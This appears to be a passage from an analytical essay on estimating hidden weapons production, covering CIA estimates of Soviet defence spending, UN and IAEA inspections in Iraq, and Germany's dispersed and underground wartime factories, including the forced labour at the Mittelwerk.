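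The ratio of roubles to dollars varied considerably between items. The CIA's *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967), prepared for the agency's director, valued that year's military and space spending at 20.4 billion roubles, or about 56 billion dollars, which is 0.36 roubles to the dollar. The ratio was 0.54 for intercontinental missiles (1.9 billion roubles and 3.5 billion dollars), and the CIA's figures imply 0.61 for the missile defences around Moscow. The overall ratio was probably lower because it included conscripts, who cost very little by American standards.

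An invented example shows how much depends on this step. Suppose a country buys 1,000 tanks in a year, an American factory would charge $1 million each, and the country's GNP is 5 billion roubles. The analysts first assume that a dollar's worth of tank costs 0.3 roubles to make. They later learn that it costs 0.6 roubles.

| | First estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks counted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
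| Cost at American prices | 1 billion dollars | 1 billion dollars |
| Roubles per dollar | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Cost in roubles | 300 million | 600 million |
| Share of GNP | 6% | 12% |

The burden doubles although the army has gained no tanks. A mistake about GNP would have a similar effect. If the country's actual output were 4 billion roubles, the corrected share would be 15%. According to *Russian Military Budget Expenditures*, a page on GlobalSecurity.org, the CIA did overstate the size of the Soviet economy.

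The share also measures what the civilian economy gave up for defence only if prices reflect costs. The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending*, written in 1975, set out the usual assumption that the resources used to make a billion roubles of arms could have produced a billion roubles of consumer goods. But Soviet planners set prices by decree, and often set weapons prices well below cost.

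### The 1976 revision

The CIA made a correction of this kind in May 1976. James Noren, a former CIA economist, gives the figures in a chapter on the agency's record, *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*:

| | Estimate in 1975 | Estimate in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence spending in 1970 | 29 billion roubles | 40–50 billion |
| Defence spending in 1975 | 34 billion roubles | 55–60 billion |
| Yearly growth | 3% | 4–5% |
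| Share of GNP | Under 8% | 11–13% |

About 90% of the increase came from what the CIA had learned about Soviet prices and costs, and very little from discovering larger programmes. The CIA's view of the size and strength of Soviet forces hardly changed. Before the revision, its *Soviet Defense Spending* had already estimated that the Soviet Union had added more than a million men since 1960 and deployed more than 2,000 intercontinental missiles, and that its 1974 defence and space programmes would have cost more than 100 billion dollars to reproduce in the United States. The CIA had underestimated the rouble cost because it thought Soviet arms factories were much more efficient than they were.

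Critics and the CIA disagreed about what prompted the revision. Western intelligence had obtained a total of 50 billion roubles for 1970, apparently leaked from inside the Soviet government. Critics said this figure forced the CIA to raise its estimate. The agency replied that its work on prices would have led to the same result. Outsiders could not easily judge who was right, because the CIA did not release the price data.

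The CIA lost a lot of credibility in Washington because of the revision. Noren recalls a Pentagon official describing growing distrust of the estimates, particularly the share of GNP. Noren finds this unfortunate because better technical intelligence was improving the physical counts in the same years.

The new estimates also showed that some obvious signatures, such as energy use, would have been poor guides to the scale of the defence economy. *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending Trends and Prospects*, a 1978 CIA assessment, found that military equipment took about a third of the final output of the machinery and metalworking industry. Yet the armed forces directly used less than 5% of the country's heat and electricity. That figure excludes the power used by arms factories, but to count it an analyst would again have had to separate the production of tanks from that of railway wagons.

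### Too low, or growing too fast?

William Lee, who had worked for the CIA, thought that the agency still underestimated Soviet spending. He subtracted everything that seemed to go to civilian users from the machinery industry's total output, and treated most of the remainder as weapons. With this method, a small percentage error in the large figures becomes a much larger percentage error in the remainder. If output is 100 billion roubles and civilian deliveries are 80 billion, the remainder is 20 billion, but a 5% error in the civilian figure shifts it by 4 billion, or a fifth. Still, the idea was sound enough to worry Soviet officials. Harrison cites a 1937 archive document in which they recognised that published industrial statistics might let someone calculate arms purchases this way.

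The economist Steven Rosefielde thought the CIA missed a large improvement in Soviet weapons because it too often treated higher prices as inflation. When a new missile costs twice as much as the old one, the increase may be inflation or the missile may be better. Analysts who call it inflation will report no real growth. By Rosefielde's reckoning, the Soviet Union had substantially overtaken the United States in military capability by the 1980s.

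Franklyn Holzman, another economist, criticised the dollar comparisons from the opposite side, because valuing Soviet conscripts at the wages of American volunteers makes a large conscript army look extremely expensive. The CIA calculated that, in dollars, Soviet defence cost 50% more than American defence in 1976, and this comparison was politically powerful. The CIA itself cautioned that the dollar costs did not measure what the Soviet Union actually spent.

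The CIA also overestimated the growth of Soviet defence spending after 1976. Its 1978 assessment expected spending to keep rising at close to its long-run rate of 4 to 5% a year. In 1983 the agency concluded that weapons purchases had been flat since 1976 and that total spending had grown much more slowly than it had thought. According to Noren, senior officials at the CIA and the Pentagon resisted this finding, as President Ronald Reagan's military buildup was gathering pace.

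Rouble prices cannot fully explain this error, because the CIA also lowered its dollar estimates. Its analysts had rechecked the physical counts before publishing. They presumably knew more about the missiles already in silos than about how many new weapons the factories were delivering each year. They took about seven years to recognise that the buildup had levelled off, which seriously weakens the claim that the counts were good.

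### What Moscow disclosed

In 1989, during Gorbachev's policy of openness, the Soviet government announced a defence budget of 77.3 billion roubles, or 8.6% of GNP by its own figures. Officials later released earlier totals on the same basis. For 1980, Harrison compares them with estimates from the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the economist Dmitri Steinberg, SIPRI and others:

| Estimate for 1980 | Billion roubles | Share of GNP |
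|---|---|---|
| DIA | 96–107 | 15.5–17.3% |
| Lee | 93–106 | 15.0–17.1% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| Steinberg | 81.2 | 13.1% |
| Soviet budget, as disclosed after 1989 | 48.9 | 7.9% |
| SIPRI | 48.7 | 7.9% |
| Soviet budget, as published at the time | 17.1 | 2.8% |

The CIA's estimate of the defence share is higher here than its 1976 estimate, partly because it uses current prices rather than 1970 prices. Lee and the CIA accused each other of bad faith for years, but their figures are nearly the same.

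The CIA's estimate of the burden was almost twice the new official figure, but that figure still valued weapons at the prices the Defence Ministry paid, which the state kept low with subsidies. Steinberg tried to add the subsidies back. For 1988, he found 44.7 billion roubles in support for arms factories and their suppliers, on top of the 34.2 billion the ministry paid for weapons, which would make the real cost 2.3 times the price. He questioned officials and former defence managers in Moscow in 1990 and 1991, and his total for 1989, including every hidden cost he could find, came to at most 133 billion roubles.

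Other claims were higher. Gorbachev wrote that he learned on taking office in 1985 that military spending was 20% of GNP, but he never explained where the number came from. In 1991 or 1992 the British economist Peter Wiles received an unsolicited photocopy of what appears to be a secret Soviet report from January 1981. It puts defence spending in 1980 at 165.6 billion roubles, one and a half times the highest estimate in the table. After Harrison removed items that most countries do not count as defence, the remainder was still 22% to 25% of GNP.

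The document's figures are suspiciously neat. Spending rises by exactly 6.36 billion roubles in three successive years, and running costs make up exactly 40% of the five-year total. Harrison suggests that the Defence Ministry may have given the document's compilers only rough percentages, from which they calculated the amounts in roubles. He gave the document 21 points out of 40 on four tests of authenticity, with none for corroboration. It is too weak as evidence to overturn the other estimates. Its figure for weapons purchases is also close to the one disclosed for 1989, so even if the document is genuine, it doesn't reveal a large stock of arms that Western analysts had missed.

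### How much room was left?

A count of weapons indicates what a country could use in a war that began tomorrow. The share of output spent on weapons matters for a longer contest, because it affects how many more the country could afford. If the invented country is willing to spend up to 20% of its GNP on tanks, it can raise its purchases from 1,000 a year to about 3,300 if each tank costs 300,000 roubles, but only to about 1,700 if each costs 600,000. A rival that counted every tank correctly without knowing the price could therefore be wrong by a factor of two about next year's production.

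Lee and Rosefielde drew opposite conclusions about the Soviet Union from similar totals. Rosefielde thought the United States was not preparing enough for war. Lee believed the Soviet economy was already near its limit, so arms control helped Moscow by restraining the only side that could still speed up.

The limit is hard to determine, because countries accept much heavier burdens in an emergency. In Harrison's figures for the Second World War, Britain's military share of national income rose from 15% in 1939 to 44% in 1940, and the American share rose from 11% in 1941 to 31% in 1942. A 15% share is very high for peacetime, but it would have left the Soviet Union with a lot of civilian industry to convert, including plants with mobilisation plans.

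The Soviet collapse does not settle whether Lee was right. If military spending had been more than the economy could sustain, cuts should have brought some relief. Gorbachev set lower defence requirements in the late 1980s to leave more for investment and consumption, but the economy still began to collapse in 1990.

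## Iraq's cover plants and the inspectors, 1981–2003

Foreign governments were wrong about whether whole weapons programmes existed in Iraq. Western estimates of Soviet defence spending could be wrong by a factor of two, but nobody doubted that the Soviet Union was building tanks. In 1990 foreign governments missed most of Iraq's large effort to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. By 2002 the United States and several other countries believed in programmes that Iraq had abandoned years earlier. UN inspectors, who worked inside Iraq for most of the 1990s, came much closer to the truth.

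### Enrichment at undeclared sites

Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, and it must be enriched to a high share of that isotope to make a uranium bomb. Iraqi officials later traced their decision to enrich uranium in secret to Israel's bombing of their Osirak reactor in 1981, according to Physics Today. They had an obvious reason to blame Israel, but their explanation is plausible because a reactor is a conspicuous target, while enrichment can go on in buildings that look like ordinary factories.

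Iraq used civilian institutions as cover for its nuclear weapons programme. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who led the programme, was vice-chairman of Iraq's Atomic Energy Commission and deputy minister of industry, so he could draw on both the declared nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and the state's factories. In its last years the programme was called Petrochemical Project 3. Its scientists ran experiments at Tuwaitha, planned industrial production at Tarmiya, with a duplicate plant at Ash Sharqat, and worked on the bomb at Al Atheer.

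Iraq's main enrichment method was electromagnetic separation. A calutron fires a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 slightly more, so it lands in a separate collector. The United States used calutrons in the Second World War and then dropped them because they consumed so much electricity. Few people expected anyone to revive them, and export officials were watching for parts for gas centrifuges, a newer technology that Iraq was also pursuing.

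Iraq also tried to hide signs that could reveal what a plant was for. Tarmiya had no security fence of its own because it stood inside a larger military zone, and its electricity came through buried cables from a substation several kilometres away. In November 1990 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no coordinated weapons programme. The 2005 *Case Study* by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman's presidential WMD Commission describes how surprised the agencies were after the 1991 Gulf War by the range of methods Iraq had been trying.

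### What the regular inspections checked

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected Iraq throughout the 1980s. Iraq reported what nuclear material it had and where it kept it, and inspectors counted the fuel and compared it with the records. They did not normally enter other buildings, even at Tuwaitha, where some of them housed enrichment experiments. The agency also scheduled visits largely by how many nuclear facilities a country had, so it inspected West Germany and Japan far more often than Iraq.

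The rules on new plants were lenient too. A state did not have to report a new facility until about six months before nuclear material arrived there, so it could spend years building an enrichment hall without reporting it. Iraq broke its agreement with the agency only when it began to process undeclared uranium.

The inspections were an obstacle to diverting the material they covered. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to extract bomb material from reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring. The IAEA reported in 1995 that this would have been a "blatant and readily detectable violation." Damage from bombing delayed the work, and Iraq never diverted the fuel. If it had, the IAEA would have noticed only at its next visit, which might have been months away.

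### How inspectors found the calutrons

Iraq lost the Gulf War in February 1991. In April the UN Security Council ordered it to declare and give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new UN Special Commission handled the rest. Iraq's early nuclear declarations listed mainly facilities the agency already knew about and left out Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat and Al Atheer.

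Inspections began on 15 May. By then Iraqi crews had stripped important equipment from Tuwaitha and Tarmiya, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They melted some of it into steel ingots, which appear in the IAEA's *Photo Gallery 2, Inspection Findings 1991-1998*. But an Iraqi defector had told the Americans about the calutrons, and satellite images showed crews moving large round objects that looked like calutron magnets. In June Iraqi guards kept an IAEA team led by David Kay out of sites at Abu Ghraib and Falluja. At Falluja, the inspectors photographed lorries leaving with calutron parts while soldiers fired over their heads. On 7 July Iraq admitted that it had been enriching uranium.

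Iraq claimed the machines had a peaceful purpose, and neither the photographs nor the admission established what they were for. In late September an IAEA team seized documents in Baghdad about the design of a nuclear weapon. When the inspectors refused to return the documents, Iraqi forces held the team in a car park for four days. After that, Iraq could no longer defend the civilian explanation.

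### The Additional Protocol

In response, the IAEA's board confirmed in 1992 that inspectors could ask to visit undeclared sites, and it began asking states to report new plants when they decided to build them. In May 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing agreement with the agency.

Under the protocol, a state must also report uranium mines, enrichment research, centrifuge manufacturing and the use of every building at a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice for another building at a site where they are already working. They can also wipe surfaces for traces of uranium, which are very difficult to clean away completely.

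These rules would have made the experiments at Tuwaitha much riskier, because an inspector who had come to count fuel could have asked to see the building next door. Tarmiya would have been harder to find, because the protocol gives inspectors no general right to search a country. They would still have needed a tip, a suspicious purchase or a revealing photograph before asking to go there. The protocol is also voluntary, and Iran, whose enrichment plants became the hardest test of the rules, stopped applying it in 2021.

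### The animal-feed plant at Al Hakam

The biological programme belonged to a research centre within the Military Industrialization Corporation, a state body that General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run for years. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), a report by the Special Commission, sets out the account Iraq eventually gave of it. Planners chose a site for a factory at Al Hakam in March 1988 and copied its layout from Iraq's main chemical weapons plant. Most of the production buildings were ready by September.

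Iraq tried to buy large fermenters abroad and signed a contract for a 5,000-litre one, but did not get an export licence. Instead, it equipped Al Hakam with nine smaller fermenters from veterinary laboratories and a production line from Taji. The programme had used the Taji line since early 1988 to make botulinum toxin, a nerve poison produced by bacteria. Together, this equipment held about 14,500 litres. Export controls made Iraq improvise but delayed it only briefly. Al Hakam began producing the toxin in April 1989 and anthrax in May. In 1990 it made about 6,000 litres of concentrated toxin and 8,425 litres of concentrated anthrax.

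After the war Iraq told inspectors that Al Hakam had always been a factory for single-cell protein (microbes grown as animal feed). This was a sensible cover because a feed plant, like a biological weapons plant, needs fermenters. The industry was also not new to Iraq, since the plant at Taji had originally made single-cell protein. The only biological weapons work Iraq admitted to was a small defensive research project with ten staff at another site.

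An April report by the United Nations (1995) lists features of the building that a feed plant would not need, such as costly filters for the air entering and leaving the animal house. A supplier told the commission that Iraq had ordered a similar system for the laboratories. Iraq denied it, and when inspectors asked for the ventilation plan, officials said that page of the drawings was missing. Iraq claimed to have planned one of the largest single-cell protein plants in the world, yet had never announced it. It had also given a false destination in the paperwork for one of the fermenters.

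Visits alone did not always reveal what a plant had been used for. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons, describes an internal report from a 1994 inspection that judged Al Hakam unsuitable for making biological weapons. The same report cleared a vaccine institute at Daura, which infuriated some of the commission's own experts. Iraq later admitted that the vaccine fermenters at Daura had produced about 5,400 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin in the winter of 1990–91.

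### Thirty-nine tons of growth medium

In autumn 1994, according to FAS, the commission reviewed everything it knew and tried to match Iraq's purchases to their known uses. The most revealing item was growth medium, a nutrient mixture for growing bacteria that hospitals use to diagnose infections. An import office with links to the weapons programme had bought nearly 39,000 kg in 1988, supposedly for the Ministry of Health.

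By Iraq's own figures, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kg a year. The order would thus have lasted them at least

39,000 kg ÷ 200 kg a year = 195 years.

But the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years. In five years the hospitals could have used at most 1,000 kg, or under 3% of the order. Iraq's consumption figures were vague and kept changing, but even if the hospitals had used ten times as much, 29,000 kg would have been left over.

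Inspectors found about 22 tons in storage, so 17 tons were missing. The United Nations report answers Iraq's explanations in detail:

| Iraq's explanation | What the commission found |
|---|---|
| Hospitals needed the medium for diagnosis | The order left out the types that hospitals used most |
| The large drums were a mistake | They held 25–100 kg, while hospitals need packs of 0.1–1 kg because opened medium soon spoils |
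| The order was a single error | Iraq bought more in 1989 and 1990, and the Health Ministry kept placing its own small orders |
| The missing 17 tons went to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed it in 1991 | Iraq reported no deliveries to areas without riots, and did not resupply the affected hospitals from the 22 tons in store |

Iraq produced delivery papers for the Health Ministry, then admitted that officials had "recreated" them.

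Taken with Iraq's other orders, the missing medium was strong evidence that Iraq had made anthrax, but it was not proof, because nobody could show where the medium had gone. The types Iraq had bought were suitable for anthrax and botulinum, and the same import office had bought machines for filling containers and a dryer that could make particles small enough to inhale. A supplier also confirmed that the office had tried to order particularly virulent strains of anthrax. A muddled health ministry might have bought too much medium, but it is hard to see why it would have placed all these orders.

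The method depended on foreign suppliers, who kept records that Iraq could not alter. A country that makes its own growth medium leaves no such records abroad. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), which investigated Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, found that Iraq had worked on making its own in the 1990s to get around sanctions. Publishing the size of the gap also showed Iraq how much medium it had to explain. When Iraq rewrote its account in July 1995, the commission strongly suspected that officials had adjusted the production figures to account for the missing 17 tons.

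### What Iraq admitted before and after Kamel left

Iraq first admitted producing biological agents on 1 July 1995, five weeks before Hussein Kamel's defection, which popular accounts often credit with exposing the biological programme. Iraqi officials told Rolf Ekéus, the head of the commission, that they had produced the agents at Al Hakam but denied putting any into weapons. They repeated the denial in a written declaration on 4 August.

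Iraq probably made this admission mainly because the accounting left it no other way to explain the growth medium. It also wanted the Security Council to lift the embargo on Iraqi oil. In late spring it had offered to deal with the biological issue once the inspectors closed their other files, and in July it threatened to stop cooperating if sanctions were not eased by 31 August.

Kamel left Baghdad for Jordan on 7 August. His government could not know what he would reveal, so it withdrew the threat and invited the inspectors back. On 17 August it told them that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents before the 1991 war. It blamed Kamel for hiding this from the leadership. Three days later, as Ekéus was leaving for the airfield, an Iraqi general suggested that he stop at Kamel's farm. In a locked chicken house there, the inspectors found boxes with more than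 half a million pages of documents, most of them about the nuclear programme.

The papers let inspectors catch further lies. Iraq denied that its intelligence service had taken part in the nuclear programme until the IAEA produced copies of Iraq's own documents (United Nations, 1997). The papers also contradicted Iraq's account of the nerve agent VX, in which laboratory work had ended in failure in 1988. The commission concluded that Iraq had made VX on an industrial scale and continued until December 1990.

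Kamel's defection was most useful for revealing the weapons and the documents. The inspectors had already got Iraq to admit the production, but without the defection they might have spent years arguing over whether any of the product had gone into bombs. In 1996 the inspectors supervised the demolition of Al Hakam.

### Weapons destroyed without a record

In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons instead of surrendering them to the UN, and it disclosed this only in March 1992. For the biological weapons, nobody could later produce a written order or agree on the dates, and officials changed their account of where they had blown up the warheads.

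Some of the claims were also false. Iraq reported destroying 89 long-range missiles but had destroyed only 83, inflating the number to conceal its attempts to build its own missiles. After that, inspectors had good reason to doubt even the correct figures in its declarations. According to the United Nations (1999), when the commission summed up its work in January 1999, it could not draw up a biological balance because neither side of the account was reliable.

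The same kind of accounting that had exposed Al Hakam was now misleading. In 1995 a gap between what Iraq had bought and what it could explain did indicate a secret programme, but the gaps that remained in 1999 came largely from destruction that Iraq could not document. In 2003 UNMOVIC, the UN inspectorate that replaced the Special Commission, used the 1999 report as a starting point for its list of unresolved issues. The list was reasonable for planning inspections, but many politicians wrongly took "unaccounted for" to mean that Iraq still had the items.

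### The false positive of 2003

In a joint estimate in October 2002, most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The estimate also stated that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile laboratories for making them, and that it probably had up to 500 tons of chemical agents. *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, the CIA's public version, described most parts of the biological programme as larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War.

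The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found almost none of what intelligence agencies had reported. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the nuclear programme had effectively ended in 1991. It found no biological stockpile or mobile laboratories, and no sign that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons. The agencies were right that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the UN allowed.

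Analysts had good reason to suspect Iraq, which had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, hidden a nuclear programme from their agencies, and lied to inspectors for years. The WMD Commission criticised them for letting their initial assumption that Iraq was still hiding something harden until they wanted proof that it had no weapons, and for treating contrary evidence as further deception. It did not blame them for the initial assumption.

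The most important example was a purchase of high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought Iraq wanted for centrifuges. Iraq said they were for rockets, and they had the same dimensions and material as the tubes in a conventional rocket it had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts called Iraq's explanation a "cover story." The Energy Department's centrifuge specialists disagreed with them, and the Iraq Survey Group later agreed that rockets were the best explanation. Iraq would have given the same explanation whether or not it was true, so analysts should have ignored it and given much more weight to the match with the rocket's dimensions.

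A small calculation shows how far an unsuccessful search ought to change someone's mind. If *p* is the chance that a programme exists before the search, and *d* is the chance that inspectors would find it if it did, then after they find nothing

chance that it exists = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that Iraq has a hidden programme, and thinks inspectors have a 60% chance of finding it if it exists. After one empty search, the analyst should be about 62% sure, and after a second, equally good and independent search, about 39%. An analyst who thinks Iraq can hide anything puts the chance of finding it at zero and stays at 80%, but even then an empty search cannot make the programme more likely.

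Before November 2002 there had been no inspectors in Iraq for almost four years, so *d* was low and the lack of evidence showed very little. Intelligence analysts already faced this difficulty in a 1997 assessment. They thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make material for a bomb once it restarted work. They had no firm evidence that it had restarted, but they could not tell whether it had.

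Bad sources made the intelligence worse. Nearly all the information on mobile laboratories came from a single informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up, and his story fitted what analysts already believed. Kamel's account had less effect, though it was broadly correct. He told UN interviewers in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, but the documents from his farm left a stronger impression because they proved how much Iraq had lied.

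The CIA reviewed its mistakes in a 2006 paper, *Misreading Intentions*, which the National Security Archive (2012) later had declassified. The paper argues that analysts neglected to look at Iraq's behaviour from the viewpoint of a paranoid dictatorship. It also concludes, in a passage quoted by PJ Media (2012), that Iraq's statements had become mostly truthful by late 1995. Iraq's confessions that year had thus brought it close to compliance but had also destroyed almost all of its credibility.

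Not all of this was avoidable. According to the Iraq Survey Group, only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew of some of his decisions to end the programmes, so even well-placed Iraqis could be honestly mistaken. Saddam also wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. The group believed he hoped to resume some of the work, and it found biological research from the 1990s that it considered suspicious. The Robb–Silberman commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, but it had no mandate to examine how politicians used those judgments.

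### What access achieved, and its price

Inspectors could take samples, open cupboards, compare a machine's serial number with an invoice, and return the next morning. By late 1995 the Special Commission was monitoring 79 biological sites, including thirteen breweries, distilleries and dairies that might have served as weapons plants. It had put seals and cameras on important equipment elsewhere. When Iraq was told to stop using some machines it had bought for banned missiles, the cameras showed its engineers still running them. A satellite could not have distinguished those machines from others in the same hall.

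The nuclear inspectors did best. By the time they left in December 1998, they had a coherent picture of the old programme and had removed or destroyed its physical capabilities, according to an IAEA report reproduced by the Acronym Institute. American agencies then estimated the state of the programme from outside Iraq and got it wrong. Inspections resumed in November 2002 and soon produced results again. Cortright, Millar and colleagues (2003), in *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq*, counted more than 350 visits in two months, which found no banned weapons. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the other inspections, was more cautious and had told the Council in February that his teams did not know "every cave and corner" of the country.

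The Special Commission's inspections were cheap. It spent about $100 million from 1991 to the end of 1995, although governments also lent it staff and aircraft. Getting Iraq to admit the inspectors was harder. Tanner regards such controls, like those of the Versailles commission, as a substitute for continuing a war, and the Security Council imposed them on Iraq only after its army had lost the Gulf War. An oil embargo kept up the pressure on Iraq, but it impoverished much of the population and gave the government a reason to bargain over every disclosure.

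Access also gave the inspecting countries a chance to spy. Iraq had long alleged such spying, and in early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the Special Commission's work to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services. By then the inspectors had left, just before American and British air strikes. Iraq did not readmit them until the United States was threatening to invade.

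The invasion began less than two weeks after ElBaradei's report. That May, the United States set up the Iraq Survey Group. The group had access to the whole country, and most of Iraq's leading officials were in custody or available for questioning. In its main report, published in autumn 2004, it reached essentially the same conclusion about the nuclear programme as ElBaradei had.

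## Dispersed and underground plants in Germany, China and Iran

Iraq's enrichment halls at Tarmiya looked like ordinary industrial buildings, which helped hide them but did not protect them from bombing. Other states have put important plants underground or spread them over many sites. Germany did both in the last two years of the Second World War, China did both from 1964, and Iran built two underground enrichment plants after 2000.

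Burial and dispersal can help a plant survive an attack or escape notice. A deep tunnel may protect a plant even when the enemy knows where it is, whereas a wooden shed is safe only while nobody finds it. The two aims can also conflict, because digging a tunnel produces heaps of rock and takes roads, power lines and thousands of workers, all of which can reveal the site. Germany and China mainly wanted their plants to survive. Iran seems to have wanted both survival and secrecy, at least until outsiders exposed its plants.

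### Scattering the German aircraft industry

Germany built its aircraft industry with air raids in mind. The new plants of the 1930s stood in open country, and the air ministry limited most buildings to about 7,000 square metres. In 1942 officials finished a plan to disperse the whole industry, but the High Command disliked it as a defensive measure and manufacturers thought it inefficient. Germany did not order general dispersal until February 1944, after American bombers with fighter escorts had attacked plants deep inside the country for several days in a row.

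The fullest account of what followed is the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947), which is based on factory visits, captured records and interrogations. Karl-Otto Saur, who directed the dispersal, told investigators that he had planned to split 27 main aircraft plants into 729 small ones, but the industry had reached about 300 when the war ended. Engine makers spread from 51 plants to 249 locations between April and August 1944. Firms moved into whatever buildings they could find, including textile mills and tram depots.

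The investigators estimated that Allied attacks reduced German production by about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, when Germany reported building 53,000. They attributed about half of the loss to direct damage and half to dispersal and the inefficient work that followed. By that estimate, dispersal reduced output by 9,000 aircraft, or about 13% of the 71,000 Germany might otherwise have built. But they thought the industry would probably have lost at least as many aircraft if it had stayed where it was, in which case dispersal caused no net loss.

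Much of the inefficiency came from doing the same job in many places. Each workshop needed its own managers, tools and stocks of material, and the head of the industry's aircraft committee estimated that dispersal required 20% more workers in jobs such as transport and inspection. In March 1944, BMW decided to move engine production from Munich to a railway tunnel in Alsace. It finished the move in September, just as the Allied armies were approaching, and had to bring the machines back. The company lost more engines through the move than through all the earlier bombing.

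German workshops making parts of the same aircraft were sometimes several hundred miles apart, so they depended on railways to move wings and other parts that workers in a single large factory could have pushed across the floor. An AI developer training one model at several sites would depend on data links in much the same way. When bombing disrupted the German railways in late 1944, assembly plants ran short of engines and parts. "In the end, dispersal defeated itself," the US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded. By then Germany was trying to bring production together again, in tunnels and in concrete bunkers with walls at least six metres thick.

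### Ball bearings and oil

About half of Germany's ball bearings came from plants around the town of Schweinfurt. The Survey's 1945 summary report, reprinted in *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987), puts their September 1943 output at 35% of its level before a raid in August. The Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers in a second raid in October and did not return for four months. Germany used the time to disperse the industry.

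The two reports differ on how long recovery took. The aircraft investigators found bearing output almost normal again after three months, while the summary puts the return to earlier levels in the autumn of 1944, after further raids. Both conclude that the shortage did not hold back aircraft production. Dispersal was only part of the reason. Manufacturers also had large stocks, designers removed up to 80% of the bearings from airframes, and most of the machine tools had survived under the rubble.

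Some industries could not disperse in time. Synthetic oil plants, which made fuel from coal, were huge structures whose parts had to stay connected. According to the US Strategic Bombing Survey, Germany put up to 350,000 men to work repairing, dispersing and burying its oil plants, but the war ended before they could finish. The largest plant, Leuna, was partly running again about ten days after the first attack in May 1944, but the bombers kept coming back, and it averaged only 9% of capacity from then until the end of the war.

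### What the Allies lost sight of

Dispersal also hid a lot from the Allies, whose intelligence on the aircraft industry was reasonably good through 1943 but worsened once the plants had scattered. They estimated that Germany produced 22,440 aircraft in 1944, but the German air force received 39,807, or 77% more. The US Strategic Bombing Survey also blamed this mistake on unreliable sources and on photo interpreters who were too optimistic about bomb damage. The Allies had also underestimated the industry's spare capacity, which was large because most plants had been working a single shift.

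The small plants that Messerschmitt built in forests were the hardest to find. At Horgau, near Augsburg, 845 people made wings, noses and tails for the Me 262 jet fighter in 21 wooden buildings with green roofs, under treetops that met overhead. Workers at a nearby forest plant assembled the jets, and pilots tested them using the motorway as a runway. Allied photo interpreters noticed the runway, and fighters destroyed many jets parked beside it. The Allies never located any of the forest factories, although they had only the last months of the war to look for them.

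At the investigators' request, Messerschmitt compared one of these factories with an underground plant in Austria:

| | Forest factory at Gauting | Underground plant at Kematen |
|---|---|---|
| Working floor space | 5,600 m² | 2,500 m² of a planned 4,200 |
| Construction time | 2 months | 10 months, and still unfinished |
| Cost | 700,000 Reichsmarks | 4,076,000 Reichsmarks |
| Cost per m² of working space | 125 Reichsmarks | 1,630 Reichsmarks |
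| Production workers | 1,200 | 729 |
| Working time lost to air raids | 50 hours a month | None |

The underground plant cost thirteen times as much per square metre of working space, but its workers could carry on during a raid, while those in the forest had to stop whenever the alarm sounded. The comparison suggests that hiding a plant can be much cheaper than fortifying it, though it covers only one pair of sites, and sheds suited Messerschmitt because building airframes takes little heavy machinery.

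### The Mittelwerk and its prisoners

Germany's best-known underground factory, the Mittelwerk near Nordhausen in central Germany, made the V-2 ballistic missile. British bombers attacked the missile research centre at Peenemünde on the night of 17 August 1943, and within days the German leadership decided to move production underground. It chose tunnels that a state company had been using to store fuel. They lay under 43 to 61 metres of rock, and trains could run inside so that missiles could be loaded onto them out of sight.

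Concentration camp prisoners converted the tunnels. The first 107 arrived on 28 August. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp*, thousands more soon followed and had to sleep in the tunnels, next to the blasting, with little water and hardly any toilets. Some did not see daylight for months. Nearly 6,000 had died by early April 1944, counting about 3,000 extremely ill prisoners whom the SS had sent to other camps.

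The first V-2s came off the line in late December, only four months after the decision. This speed depended on the existing tunnels as well as the brutality. Steady production took much longer. From September 1944 the factory made 600 to 700 missiles a month, still below its target of 900.

Most of the prisoners in the region did digging or building work and never worked on a missile. In March 1945 the camp system held about 40,000 people. Fewer than 6,000 at the main camp and a small number elsewhere worked in production. Smithsonian Magazine's *Wonder Weapons and Slave Labor* (2020) describes the later tunnelling projects around Nordhausen, which killed several thousand more people. None of these plants was complete by the end of the war. In the Mittelbau-Dora Memorial's *The Final Tally*, historians estimate that about 60,000 people were deported to the camps and at least 20,000 died.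 The SS had registered only about 12,000 of the deaths.

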